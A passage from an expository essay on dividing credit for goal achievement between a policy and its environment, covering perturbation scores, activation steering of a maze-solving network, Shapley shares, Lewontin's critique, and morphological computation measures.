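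Bostock's first example was a room that loses no heat, with a thermostat that can heat or cool by any amount. At each step, the thermostat corrects 1 per cent of the deviation from 25 °C that it measured one step earlier. The room starts at 35 °C, and the disturbance is a thousandth of a degree. With the actions frozen, the disturbance stays the same size forever. With the thermostat responding, it shrinks to about 1/25,000 of its original size over 1,000 steps, which gives a score of 10.1 nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Doubling the strength of the thermostat roughly doubles the score. A large, regular swing in outside temperature doesn't change the score, because it is the same in all three runs and cancels out.

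### Two loops with the same behaviour

Most environments also remove part of a disturbance themselves. Let x be the distance from the target, and let the next distance be

x′ = ax + bu

where u is the action, b is its strength, and a is the share of the distance that would remain without any action. The policy pushes back in proportion to the distance, so u = −kx. The closed loop is then x′ = (a − bk)x, and a disturbance shrinks by the factor a − bk per step. With the actions frozen, bu is the same in the disturbed and original runs and cancels out, so the disturbance changes by the factor a. The score per step is therefore ln(a/(a − bk)), and the total contraction is the sum of two parts:

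−ln(a − bk) = −ln a + ln(a/(a − bk))

The first part on the right belongs to the environment and the second to the policy's response.

| | a = 0.9, bk = 0.4 | a = 1.1, bk = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance left after one step, policy responding | 50% | 50% |
| Disturbance left after one step, actions frozen | 90% | 110% |
| Total contraction per step | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Environment's part | 0.105 nats | −0.095 nats |
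| Policy's part | 0.588 nats | 0.788 nats |

Both loops halve the distance to the target at each step, so nobody could distinguish them using only a record of states. In the left-hand column, the environment would reach the target without the policy, only more slowly. In the right-hand column, the environment would move away from the target without the policy, so the policy has to cancel this drift and supply all of the contraction.

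The policy's measured effect depends on when we measure. After five steps of the left-hand system, 59 per cent of the disturbance remains if the actions are frozen and 3 per cent if the policy responds. After fifty steps, only half a per cent remains with the actions frozen, so measurement error could easily hide the difference between the two cases.

Suppose the disturbance is a lasting load that adds a constant amount d to x at every step, rather than a single push. With a = 0.9 and the actions frozen, x ends up 10d away from the target. With the policy responding, it ends up 2d away. The policy's score for a lasting load therefore levels off at ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while its score for a single push grows by 0.588 nats with every step. The error of 2d remains because a controller that acts only in proportion to the error can offset a lasting load only while there is some error. An engine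 with a governor runs slightly slower under a heavier load for the same reason.

The measure covers only small disturbances around the actual run, but it can succeed where the information bound in the previous section fails, as with the policy that balances a pendulum upright. If someone very slightly tilts a balanced, metre-long pendulum and freezes the motor, the tilt grows roughly tenfold within a second. If the policy responds, the tilt disappears, so the policy gets a high score.

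### Where the measure breaks down

A policy that reacts too strongly can get a negative score or none at all. In the linear system with a = 0.1 and bk = 0.4, 10 per cent of a disturbance remains after one step without a response. With the response, the system overshoots, and 30 per cent remains on the other side of the target. The two differences have opposite signs, so their ratio is negative and has no logarithm. After two steps both are positive again, and the score is −2.2 nats. The closed loop still converges, but near this very stable point the policy slows convergence. Under a lasting load, the same policy reduces the final error from 1.11d to 0.77d and scores +0.37 nats. Using absolute values would remove the undefined cases, but the policy's score would still depend on the kind of disturbance.

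The on-off thermostat has a related problem. A tiny change in temperature usually doesn't alter when the heater switches, so the live and frozen runs are identical and the score is zero. Larger changes can alter the timing. For example, when it is 5 °C outdoors, a room that starts at 10 °C is at 20.3 °C after 110 minutes, with its heater about to switch off. A room that starts at 12 °C has already cooled to 18.9 °C by then, because its heater switched off ten minutes earlier. If the second room had replayed the first room's switching, it would be 0.6 degrees warmer than the first. It is instead 1.4 degrees colder, so the score is undefined even though both thermostats are working properly.

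For this thermostat, it is better to disturb the outdoor temperature and measure the band's position. When it gets two degrees colder outside, the band moves down by only 0.2 degrees, while the replay leaves the room about two degrees colder. This gives a score of about 2.3 nats.

A high score for small disturbances doesn't show how large a disturbance the policy can handle. In the system with a = 1.1, suppose the motor can move x by at most 1 per step. At a distance of 10 from the target, the environment's drift also moves x away by 1 per step. Beyond that distance, the system escapes even with the motor at its limit, although the policy still scores 0.788 nats per step near the target.

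A policy that pushes steadily without reacting always scores zero, because freezing its actions changes nothing. The measure is meant to capture corrections, so a score of zero doesn't mean that the policy is unnecessary. In the five-cell corridor, the "always right" policy brings walkers from different cells together at the goal. Replaying its actions does the same, so the measure attributes all of this convergence to the environment, even though the walkers would stay in different cells if they didn't move.

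### Chaotic walking

In a chaotic system, small disturbances grow exponentially until two runs differ as much as any two runs of the system do. After that, the ratio in Bostock's measure depends mostly on when someone takes the measurement.

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found such growth in trained policies. They measured the largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a very small disturbance grows in its fastest-growing direction. This exponent is −0.693 per step for the loops in the table above. They tested three learning algorithms on seven simulated tasks and compared the trained policies with a controller that takes no actions.

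Without actions, the exponent was zero in every task. One would expect this for a cart on a track, since it stays wherever someone moves it if nobody pushes it again. Policies trained with two of the algorithms, SAC and TD3, had negative exponents on the three simpler tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, so the policies themselves brought nearby runs together. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running cheetah, every algorithm produced positive exponents.

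These policies still performed well. On the walking task, policies trained with the third algorithm, Dreamer V3, earned 949 of 1,000 points. Their exponent was 0.16 per step, so a disturbance would grow about 3,200-fold in fifty steps. Young and Pugeault also tilted the torso of a walker trained with SAC by five ten-thousandths of a degree, and after about fifty steps its movements had clearly diverged from those without the tilt.

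A policy can keep the walker upright even if the exponent is positive. Two walkers can both keep walking with their legs in different positions, and Flint's definition requires only that the system return to its target set. But measuring the reward instead of the full state doesn't remove the chaos. Young and Pugeault found that rewards on these four tasks were chaotic too, and that a single small disturbance could lower the total reward considerably.

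The comparison also removes the actions instead of freezing them. A walker that takes no actions presumably spends most of the run on the floor, where small disturbances have little effect. A fairer test would be to push a walker in mid-stride and compare how often it is still walking ten seconds later with the policy responding and with its motor commands frozen.

### Changing the goal

Another test is to change the policy's goal without changing the environment. If the system then converges to a different place, the policy helps determine the endpoint. Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change is enough to redirect it in this way. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot in the valley try to put the ball at the highest point instead of the lowest. No comparably small change would give a ball rolling by itself a new resting place. Flint treats a tree as an intermediate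 case, because giving it leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

The test can detect a working policy even when the environment alone would produce the same result. When it is 20 °C outdoors, the room stays near 20 °C whether or not the thermostat works. If someone turns the dial up to 25 °C, the room warms to 25 °C only if the thermostat works. Warming therefore shows that the thermostat was already able to act, even though it wasn't needed to keep the room near 20 °C.

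Retargetability and correction are separate properties. In the linear system with a = 0.9, a constant action u = c brings x to 10bc from any start. Changing c moves the endpoint, so the system is retargetable, but its Bostock score is zero.

The endpoint may also follow only part of the way. If the policy that reacts to x now aims at g instead of zero, its action is u = −k(x − g), and the system settles where

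x = bkg / (1 − a + bk)

With a = 0.9 and bk = 0.4, the state settles at 0.8g, because the environment still pulls it towards zero. With a = 1.1 and bk = 0.6, it settles at 1.2g, because the environment pushes it away from zero.

### Steering a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) retargeted a trained policy by changing a single number inside it, in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. The policy, a network with 3.5 million parameters, moves through mazes to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the policy sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

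The network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 activations about halfway through. In eleven of them, the active area moved with the cheese. To test whether the policy used these eleven channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with those from another maze. At the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, the most probable move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy mainly through what they encode about the cheese's position.

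The researchers then removed the cheese and set one activation in one channel to a large positive value, at the position corresponding to a chosen square. The policy often walked towards that square. To measure the effect, they took the direct path from the start to each square and calculated the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities of making each move along it. For a path of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, this is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

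In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average of 0.647 over all squares, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Choosing at random among the policy's five actions would give 0.2. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

These figures are average probabilities per move, not success rates. A policy that made each correct move with probability 0.647 would complete a direct path of twenty moves only about once in 6,000 attempts. The average also includes squares that the policy would have visited without any edit, so Mini and colleagues compared the edited policy with the original at different distances from the path to the top-right corner. Editing raised the probability at every distance, but squares further away remained harder to reach. Where the policy ends up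 depends partly on the edited activation and partly on its learned tendency to head for the corner.

### When the endpoint does not follow

If the endpoint doesn't change, the new target may be out of reach. When it is 20 °C outdoors, turning the thermostat down to 15 °C has no effect on the room, because a heater can't cool it. The thermostat responds correctly by keeping the heater off.

An edit may also fail because it is too weak or too strong. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attempts to steer a trained agent onto a longer route by editing its internal plan. Success was less likely with weak edits, because they hardly changed the plan, and with very strong ones, because they pushed the activations outside the range that the network normally produces. Changing the plan at more squares helped when the edits were weak but reduced success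 when they were strong. An experimenter who had tried only one strength might have wrongly concluded that the plan had no influence on the agent's route.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the experimenters copied activations into a language model, one layer at a time, from a grid in which the agent or the goal was in a different place. The model's chosen action never changed in 456 runs, nor in 144 controls where it should have stayed the same. The controls suggest that the edits didn't damage the model, but an edit with no effect would also have passed them. The model may represent the goal in several layers, so that changing one isn't enough.

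Experimenters can change a written instruction without having to find the goal inside the network. In *ManipScope*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots this way. They put several objects in front of a robot, recorded the exact starting state and replayed it once for each object, with an instruction that named that object as the target. A robot that always picks up the same object follows only one of the instructions.

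Ten trained policies followed every instruction in 39 of 1,000 starting states, or 3.9 per cent. A robot that ignored the instructions and chose an object at random each time would average 16 per cent. With two objects, for example, it would get both runs right a quarter of the time. The trained policies did worse than chance because in 68 per cent of the states they moved the same object first, whatever the instruction was. An agent based on GPT-6 followed every instruction in 44 of 50 states, so the tasks were possible.

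Li and colleagues then tested other explanations. Five of six policies also ignored a request for the blue block in tasks they had trained on, in all 100 runs, so the unfamiliar scenes were not the cause. Nine of the ten policies could complete at least nine of the ten related training tasks, so they did not generally lack the necessary skills. Each block task used for training had one fixed goal, so a policy never needed the instruction to choose between blocks. The policies preferred the object that was handled first in the training demonstrations.

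An ordinary success rate would have hidden this. The policies succeeded in 77 per cent of runs in a scene where the instruction asked for the smaller block, which they happened to prefer, but in only 1.2 per cent where it asked for a block on a plate.

These failures don't make the environment responsible for the result, because the blocks would have stayed on the table if the robot hadn't moved, and the policy's learned preference determined which one it picked up. The failures show only that the instruction didn't control this choice. One of the policies could also pursue other targets when a separate agent chose them. By itself, it failed to follow at least one instruction in every one of the ten states in each of three scenes. When the agent chose the object and the policy only carried out the movement, they followed every instruction in seven, six and three of the ten states in the three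 scenes, respectively.

A new target should also differ from the targets used in training. Li and colleagues tested two policies on a set of tasks from LIBERO, where the policies had learned to reach objects in two positions. When a new instruction switched the target from one of these positions to the other, the policies followed it in at least 99 per cent of runs. When the new target was elsewhere, one policy followed the instruction in 49 of 400 runs and the other in none.

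## Can credit be divided when policy and environment depend on each other?

Most of the tests so far change the policy and keep the environment fixed. They can show that a policy matters, but to divide the credit, an experimenter also has to change the environment. The division then depends on how the effects of the policy and the environment combine.

### Both needed, or either enough

On a cold day (5 °C outdoors), the room needs both the thermostat and the heater to stay near 20 °C. On a mild day (20 °C outdoors), a room that starts at 20 °C stays there with or without the thermostat. A working thermostat would also have kept it there on a cold day. In the table, 1 means the room stays near 20 °C and 0 means it doesn't. The substitute policy never switches the heater on. The substitute environment is a broken heater in the top row and a cold day in the bottom row.

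| | Nothing replaced | Policy replaced | Environment replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold day, working heater | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mild day | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If we credit each part with what is lost when we replace it alone, policy and environment each get full credit on the cold day, for a total of 200 per cent. On the mild day neither gets any credit, although the room would be cold if we replaced both. The Go player with Shin Jinseo behind him gets no credit either, like the thermostat on the mild day.

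The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing a team's earnings that always distributes exactly the total. It adds the members one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each member the average of what they add. Write v(P) for the success rate with only the actual policy in place, and v(E) for the rate with only the actual environment. Then

policy's share = ½ [v(P) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(E)]

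The policy's share is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ on the cold day and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ on the mild day. The environment's share is also ½ on both days.

The shares now add up, but they are the same on the cold day, when a single fault ruins the result, as on the mild day, when it takes two. An engineer would want to tell these situations apart. The quantity v(both) − v(P) − v(E) + v(neither), which statisticians call the interaction, is +1 on the cold day and −1 on the mild one. Two shares can't carry as much information as four success rates, so it is better to report all four rates.

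Looking at the record of a particular run can also help. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes predicting the effects of a cause from working out what caused an outcome that has already occurred. On the mild day, the record shows that the heater never came on, so the weather kept the room warm and the thermostat was only a backup. On the cold day, the record shows the thermostat switching and the heater heating, and gives no reason to rank one above the other.

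### Choosing a reference environment

To apply Shapley's rule, the experimenter needs a success rate for the policy without its environment. A policy has to run in some environment, so the experimenter must choose a reference environment to replace the original. Similarly, measuring the success rate without the policy requires a substitute policy.

For the ball in the valley, a natural reference environment is a flat floor, where the ball stays where it is put. If a robot can push the ball across a flat floor to the target spot, then the robot and the valley are each sufficient alone, and each gets half the credit. If the reference environment is instead a hill with the target spot at the top, and the robot is too weak to push the ball uphill, then the robot adds nothing whether it is added before or after the valley, and the valley gets all the credit. The split changes even though the robot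 and the valley are the same in both calculations and the robot never has to act on a hill.

### Lewontin's argument

The geneticist Richard Lewontin argued in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974) that an effect cannot be divided into shares when its causes interact. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks. But if one man lays the bricks and the other only prepares the mortar, it is absurd to measure their contributions by comparing the volumes of brick and mortar. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to ascribe some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment.

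Researchers often avoid this problem by dividing up the variation between cases instead. They use the analysis of variance to estimate how much of the difference between individuals is associated with differences in their genes and how much with differences in their environments. Lewontin objects that the estimate describes only the population studied.

Suppose half of a large group of rooms have working thermostats and half have broken ones. A room scores 1 if it stays near 20 °C and 0 otherwise, and it fails only if its thermostat is broken and the day is cold. If one day in ten is cold, rooms with working thermostats average 1 and the others average 0.9. The variance between these averages is 0.0025, out of a total variance of 0.0475, so the thermostat accounts for about 5 per cent. In a colder climate, it would account for a much larger share.

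| Cold days | Due to thermostat | Due to weather | Due to interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5% | 47% | 47% |
| 9 in 10 | 82% | 9% | 9% |

The thermostats, heaters and rooms are identical in both rows. The weather's share also isn't the amount of variation that would disappear if the weather stopped varying. If every day were cold, half the rooms would always fail, so the total variance in the top row would rise from 0.0475 to 0.25. Lewontin makes the same point about genes, that fixing one source of variation can increase the total.

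Researchers could divide the credit using a standard mix of conditions, but they would have to agree on the mix. *Diversity and its causes*, a review of Lewontin's work, lists candidates such as a uniform mix, one that suits the researcher's interests, or whatever mix history has produced. A benchmark designer faces the same choice when picking test environments for a trained policy, and that choice can make the policy's share large or small.

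Interaction can account for nearly all of the variation. If a player guesses a coin toss at random, the chance of success is one half whichever way the coin lands and whichever side the player names. The coin by itself explains nothing, nor does the guess, and the interaction explains everything. Cloud and Laber (2020), in *Variance decompositions for extensive-form games*, found something similar in poker. They analysed about 150,000 hands played against the poker program DeepStack, and trained a neural network to predict a player's profit from the cards dealt. For most players, the cards alone explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in profit per hand. Cloud and Laber attribute most of the rest to the players' own randomness and to its interaction with the cards. (They measured the cards' share by how much the network's predictions varied, so a network that predicted poorly would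 have understated it.)

They warn against concluding that poker involves little luck. Rock paper scissors has no chance events, so chance has a share of zero, yet the result is completely random when both players choose at random.

Lewontin allows an exception when each cause makes the same difference regardless of the others, because the effects then add up and the population no longer matters. In the linear loop of the previous section, with a = 0.9 and bk = 0.4, the environment removes 10 per cent of the starting distance in one step and the policy removes 40 per cent, so together they remove 50 per cent. Over two steps, the effects no longer add up. The environment alone would remove 19 per cent and the policy alone 64 per cent, which sum to 83 per cent, but together they remove 75 per cent.

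Lewontin recommends recording the result for every combination of genotype and environment instead of assigning shares. Biologists call this record a *norm of reaction*. The table of four success rates for the thermostat is a small example, with policies in place of genotypes.

### Replies to Lewontin

Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, agrees that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool, but argues that we can still assign responsibility in a single case. He defines the strength of a cause as the difference between the actual result and the result under a stated alternative, with everything else held fixed. In his fictional example, a genetically modified plant grows to 85 units with expensive fertiliser. The same plant would have reached 55 with average fertiliser, and a plant of the normal breed would have reached 80 with the expensive fertiliser. Relative to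 these alternatives, the fertiliser's strength is 30 and the breed's is 5.

Which of two factors ranks higher can depend on the changes being compared. Northcott describes a farmer whose crop averages 50 units in height. If changing the mix of fertilisers would add 7.5 units and changing the mix of breeds would add 2.5, the farmer should spend the money on fertiliser. But the breed is the better investment if the options are a smaller improvement in fertiliser, which adds 3 units, and a complete switch to the modified breed, which adds 5.

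In Northcott's view, people think genes and environment can't be ranked because they implicitly compare each with its absence. A plant with no genes or no environment would have a height of zero, so each gets credit for all 85 units, as in the cold day example. His definition gives clear answers, but these are differences between named alternatives and need not add up to the whole. They are enough for deciding whether to retrain a robot or redesign its legs, but they don't give the policy a percentage that stays the same whatever it is compared with.

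*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of a particle acted on by gravity and electricity. It makes sense to ask which contributes more to the particle's acceleration, because Newton's law gives one force and Coulomb's law gives the other. The forces on a pendulum balanced by a motor also add up at any moment. But the motor's force depends on how far gravity has already tilted the pendulum, so adding up the forces over a minute doesn't tell us how much of its staying upright is due to the motor.

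Other critics think the debate around Lewontin mixes several questions. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples don't clearly separate the effect of a location from the effects of factors that can be measured there. We can know that yields differ between two fields without knowing whether rain or soil is the reason. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, traces the dispute between Lewontin and his opponent Neven Sesardic partly to their different concepts of genetic causation.

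### Measuring the body's contribution

Roboticists have tried to measure the environment's contribution directly. They use the term *morphological computation* for the contribution to behaviour that comes from the body and its surroundings rather than the controller. Passive dynamic walkers are the standard example. Zahedi and Ay also cite insect wings, whose shape in flight results from the interaction of muscles, air and the wing's elasticity.

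Let W be the current state of the world, which includes the body, A the action, and W′ the next state. Zahedi and Ay propose two measures, each scaled to run from 0 (no contribution from the world) to 1:

MC_A = 1 − I(W′;A|W) / log₂ n

MC_W = I(W′;W|A) / log₂ n

Here n is the number of possible states. I(W′;A|W) is the number of bits the action adds to a prediction of the next state when the current state is known, and I(W′;W|A) is the number the current state adds when the action is known. Under MC_A, the world gets full credit minus what the action adds, whereas under MC_W it gets credit only for what the state adds.

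Zahedi and Ay first tried the measures on a world with two states and two actions. With random actions, both measures are 1 if the next state always copies the current one, and 0 if it always copies the action. They disagree if the next state is pure noise. MC_A is then 1 because the action has no effect on the next state, and MC_W is 0 because the current state has no effect either.

The same disagreement appears if the policy is deterministic. Suppose the policy always picks the action that matches the state, and the next state copies the action. The action alone determines the next state, so the world's contribution should be zero. But the current state already reveals the action, so learning the action adds nothing to the prediction. I(W′;A|W) is therefore zero and MC_A is 1, which assigns everything to the world. This happens with any deterministic policy, in every environment. MC_W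 is 0 in this example because the action also reveals the state. A thermostat's action reveals only whether the room is below 20 °C, so the exact temperature still helps to predict the next one, and MC_W can be above zero.

In a second experiment, Zahedi and Ay simulated a frictionless pendulum and a controller that keeps it spinning at one turn per second. The controller acts only when the measured speed is off by more than a set tolerance. With a wide tolerance and an exact sensor, the controller stopped acting after about two seconds, and inertia kept the pendulum spinning. The measures based on MC_A were about 1, and those based on MC_W were 0.54, their highest value in any setting. With no tolerance, the controller acted all the time. The MC_W measures fell to nearly zero, as expected, but the MC_A measures stayed close to 1 because the speed fully determined the actions.

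Zahedi and Ay added noise to the sensor so that the speed would no longer determine the action. This helps only if the analyst uses the true speed. The controller's action was still an exact function of the noisy reading, and their measures used readings in place of true speeds, so in principle the noise should not have lowered MC_A at all. (They grouped the readings into 30 bins, which may have lowered it a little.)

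A better remedy is to randomise the actions themselves. In the world where the next state copies the action, if the policy picks the other action one time in ten, the action adds 0.47 bits and MC_A falls from 1 to 0.53. If a coin decides every action, the action adds a full bit and MC_A is 0, the correct value. MC_A therefore depends on how random the policy is, even when the environment responds to actions in the same way. Completely random actions remove this dependence, but they take a robot to states that its trained policy would never visit, such as lying on the floor.

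Zahedi and Ay (2013) concluded that both measures capture something important and that neither is final. They suggested treating a disagreement between the two as a sign of a deterministic policy, but their own example of pure noise gives the same disagreement. According to *How Morphological Computation shapes Integrated Information in Embodied Agents* (Langer and Ay, 2021), the same Zahedi, Keyan Ghazi-Zahedi, later compared several measures and recommended one based on MC_W.

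Langer and Ay applied a version of that measure to a simulated two-wheeled robot on a racetrack. The robot dies if its body touches a wall, and it has two feelers that detect only whether they are touching one. The measured contribution of the body and its surroundings kept rising as the feelers got longer, but the robot was most likely to survive with feelers of medium length. Very long feelers touch a wall most of the time whatever the robot does. This makes the next reading easy to predict from the current one, which raises the measure, but the readings no longer help the robot steer. These measures quantify what determines the next state, so a high value doesn't mean that the environment is helping the system reach its target.

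### Shared, unique and synergistic information

Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh (2015), in *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop*, tried to reconcile the two measures by splitting the information about the next state into four parts:

- *unique to the state*, which only W provides;
- *unique to the action*, which only A provides;
- *shared*, which either of them provides without the other;
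- *synergistic*, which only the two together provide.

The four parts add up to the total information that the state and action together provide about W′. The state alone provides its unique part plus the shared part, and the same is true of the action. So I(W′;A|W) is the action's unique part plus the synergy, and I(W′;W|A) is the state's unique part plus the synergy.

These relations give three equations for four unknowns, so one part needs a separate definition. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh define the state's unique part as the least information about the next state that the state could add to what the action provides. This is the smallest value of I(W′;W|A) across all joint distributions of W, A and W′ that preserve the observed relations between state and next state and between action and next state.

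The table applies the definition to the world with two states, with all amounts in bits.

| Next state | Policy | Unique to state | Unique to action | Shared | Synergy | MC_A | MC_W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the state | Random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies the action | Random | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shows whether state and action match | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
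| Copies both if they match, otherwise random | Random | 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Copies the action | Matches the state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pure noise | Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The decomposition separates the last two rows, which MC_A and MC_W cannot do. It also explains the row where the next state shows whether the state and action match, which is another form of the coin-guessing game. MC_W assigns the whole bit in that row to the world, even though the state alone predicts nothing. Ghazi-Zahedi and Rauh therefore recommend the state's unique part as the measure of morphological computation. In their simulations with random actions, MC_W stayed above zero even where the action had the stronger influence on the next state, while the unique part vanished.

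When a deterministic policy assigns a different action to each state, the decomposition classifies all the information as shared but doesn't determine how to divide credit for it between the policy and the environment. Their measure also requires access to the true state of the world, which a robot doesn't have, and they acknowledge that it is based on correlations, not causal effects.

The decomposition also does not distinguish the cold day from the mild day. Suppose two switches are each on half the time, independently of each other. If a lamp lights only when both are on, the decomposition gives 0.31 bits of shared information and 0.5 bits of synergy. It gives the same numbers if the lamp lights when at least one is on, because swapping "on" and "off" everywhere turns one arrangement into the other.

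### Skill and luck

One method from reinforcement learning divides credit in a way that avoids interactions, by following a single run in chronological order. *Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) begins with the example of two people who buy lottery tickets with their favourite numbers, one of whom wins a million dollars. The winner's choice led to the prize, but it was no better on average than the other person's, so we attribute the difference to luck.

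The split starts from a baseline policy π. Let V(s) be its average return from state s, where the return is the total discounted reward, and let Q(s,a) be the average return if the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. The *advantage* of the action is

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Pan and Schölkopf treat chance as a second player, called nature, which picks the next state after each action. Nature's advantage is the value of the state it picks minus the average value of the states it might have picked:

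B(s,a,s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s,a]

The return G of any run is then exactly

G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ [A(sₜ,aₜ) + γ B(sₜ,aₜ,sₜ₊₁)]

where γ is the discount factor. The A terms are skill and the B terms are luck. The formula holds because each step's skill and luck together account for the change in expected return during that step, and adding up all the changes leads from the starting value to the actual return.

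In a small example, a robot is one cell to the left of its goal with one move remaining. Arriving earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the wheels slip in one attempt out of ten. The baseline policy chooses left or right with equal probability, so the robot arrives with probability 0.45.

| What happens | Starting value | Skill | Luck | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves right and arrives | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 1 |
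| Robot moves right and slips | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Robot moves left | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0 | 0 |

The robot gets the same credit for moving right whether or not the wheels slip, and luck averages out to zero.

Pan and Schölkopf developed the split to help agents learn from recorded data, where the baseline is the policy whose value the agent is trying to estimate. If we use the split to measure credit, a deterministic policy that serves as its own baseline always has zero skill, because each of its actions has exactly the average value of what it would do anyway. In the example, a policy that always moves right would have a starting value of 0.9 but no skill. To credit it, we have to use another policy as the baseline, and its average skill is then its lead over that baseline.

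In the five-cell corridor with a limit of four steps, let the random policy be the baseline. Its chance of arriving is 1/16 at the start and doubles with each move to the right, to 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1. Crediting each move with the increase it produces gives the four moves 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, which add up to 15/16, the trained policy's lead in success rate. These shares depend on the order of the moves. The last move gets eight times as much credit as the first, although the walker needed all four to arrive.

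The corridor has no chance events, so luck is zero, but the environment may still have contributed. The B terms cover only the environment's unpredictable effects, and its reliable effects are already in the starting value. For the ball in the valley, the starting value is 1 under any policy, and both skill and luck are zero. To measure the valley's contribution, we would have to compare that starting value with the one on a flat floor or in another reference environment.

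So the less predictable the environment's help is, the more of it counts as luck. If a current always carries a boat to its destination, the starting value already includes all of the current's help. If the current runs on only half of all days, and nobody knows which until the boat has set out, the starting value is 0.5. When a boat does drift to its destination, the other 0.5 is luck, although the current has carried it just as far as in the first case.

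## Where does the optimizing system end and its environment begin?

Raffin and colleagues counted the controllers at their robots' joints as part of the environment, so their policy, a set of sine curves, used no feedback. If they had counted the controllers as part of the policy, it would have used feedback, even though the robot and its gait were the same. Every comparison between a policy and its environment depends on a choice like this, and researchers disagree about whether there is a right one.

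### Trees and livers

Flint thinks many optimizing systems have no internal boundary between the part that does the optimizing and the part it works on. In *The ground of optimization*, he uses *duality* to mean the extent to which an observer can separate the two. A robot moving a vase has high duality. It can cope with many changes to the vase and the room, but many tiny changes to the robot itself would disable it.

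A tree has low duality. Flint imagines one in a sealed block of soil and air, a hundred metres on each side. The system develops towards a full-grown tree whether it starts with a seed, a sapling or a half-grown tree. If someone cuts off a branch, or even fells the trunk at its base, the tree grows back. Natural selection may explain why trees exist, but it isn't part of the block and doesn't drive this tree's growth. DNA seems a better candidate for the engine, since small changes to it can disable a tree, but every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies hardly matters, and DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell and the water and energy that the whole tree collects.

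Flint adds that it would be equally wrong to call a robot's memory the true engine, apart from the machinery that runs the code stored in it. By that argument, a trained network isn't the engine of its robot either. The argument rules out a unique engine, but an experimenter can still measure the effect of a part, for example by replacing the network's weights and leaving everything else in place.

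The liver example comes from Filan. If his liver failed, he couldn't work, and his bank balance would fall. It is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. A test that removes or scrambles the part would therefore classify the liver as an optimizer of his bank balance, which he considers plainly wrong. Yudkowsky's requirement that talk of goals shorten the description excludes the bottle cap, but it doesn't obviously exclude a liver, which is much more complicated.

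Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that the liver is necessary to it. He thinks there is no answer to whether the liver is "doing" the optimizing, just as it makes no sense to ask whether a planet or its star does the orbiting, or whether a car's fuel pump is the true engine of its motion.

This reply is a larger concession than necessary. One reader of Filan's example pointed out that the liver affects the bank balance only through the person's health, so the liver is better described as optimizing health. Another suggested asking what a part can sense. The liver senses the blood but not the bank account. An experimenter could check this by adding a toxin to the blood and withdrawing money from the account, since only the toxin would change what the liver does. This test identifies what the liver regulates, even if nobody can say which part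 of the person is the optimizer.

### Adding a program to an environment

Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the earlier study that inferred preferences from an unbroken vase, liked Flint's definition and also used it to single out goal-directed programs. He proposed that a computer program is goal-directed if adding it to some environment turns that environment into an optimizing system with interesting target states.

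Shah's proposal counts a program as goal-directed if adding it to some environment would turn that environment into an optimizing system. The ball and valley are already an optimizing system, so adding a robot with the same goal can't turn them into one. But a robot that pushes the ball to a marked spot from anywhere on a flat floor does turn the floor and ball into an optimizing system. Its program therefore counts as goal-directed, even when the robot stands idle in the valley. The proposal identifies what a program can do in some environment, which may be quite different from what it contributed to a particular result.

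It also explains why the Go player with Shin Jinseo behind him is optimizing, since he would make a win more likely in an ordinary game against a weaker opponent. Filan suggests in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* that Flint's definition gives the right answer here too. But Flint's definition applies to the board and both players together. That system tends towards a win, and would do so more reliably if the first player left, so the definition doesn't show that he is the one optimizing.

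The proposal is easy to satisfy because it allows any environment. Suppose a robot is complete except for the program that sends current to its motors. Adding that program turns the robot and its surroundings into an optimizing system, so the motor program would count as goal-directed unless a further condition excludes it. If we extended the proposal to organs, a liver transplanted into a patient who needs one would count for the same reason. We could require that the environment not already contain a plan for reaching the target, but to check this we would have to examine how the rest of the system works.

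### Looking at the mechanism

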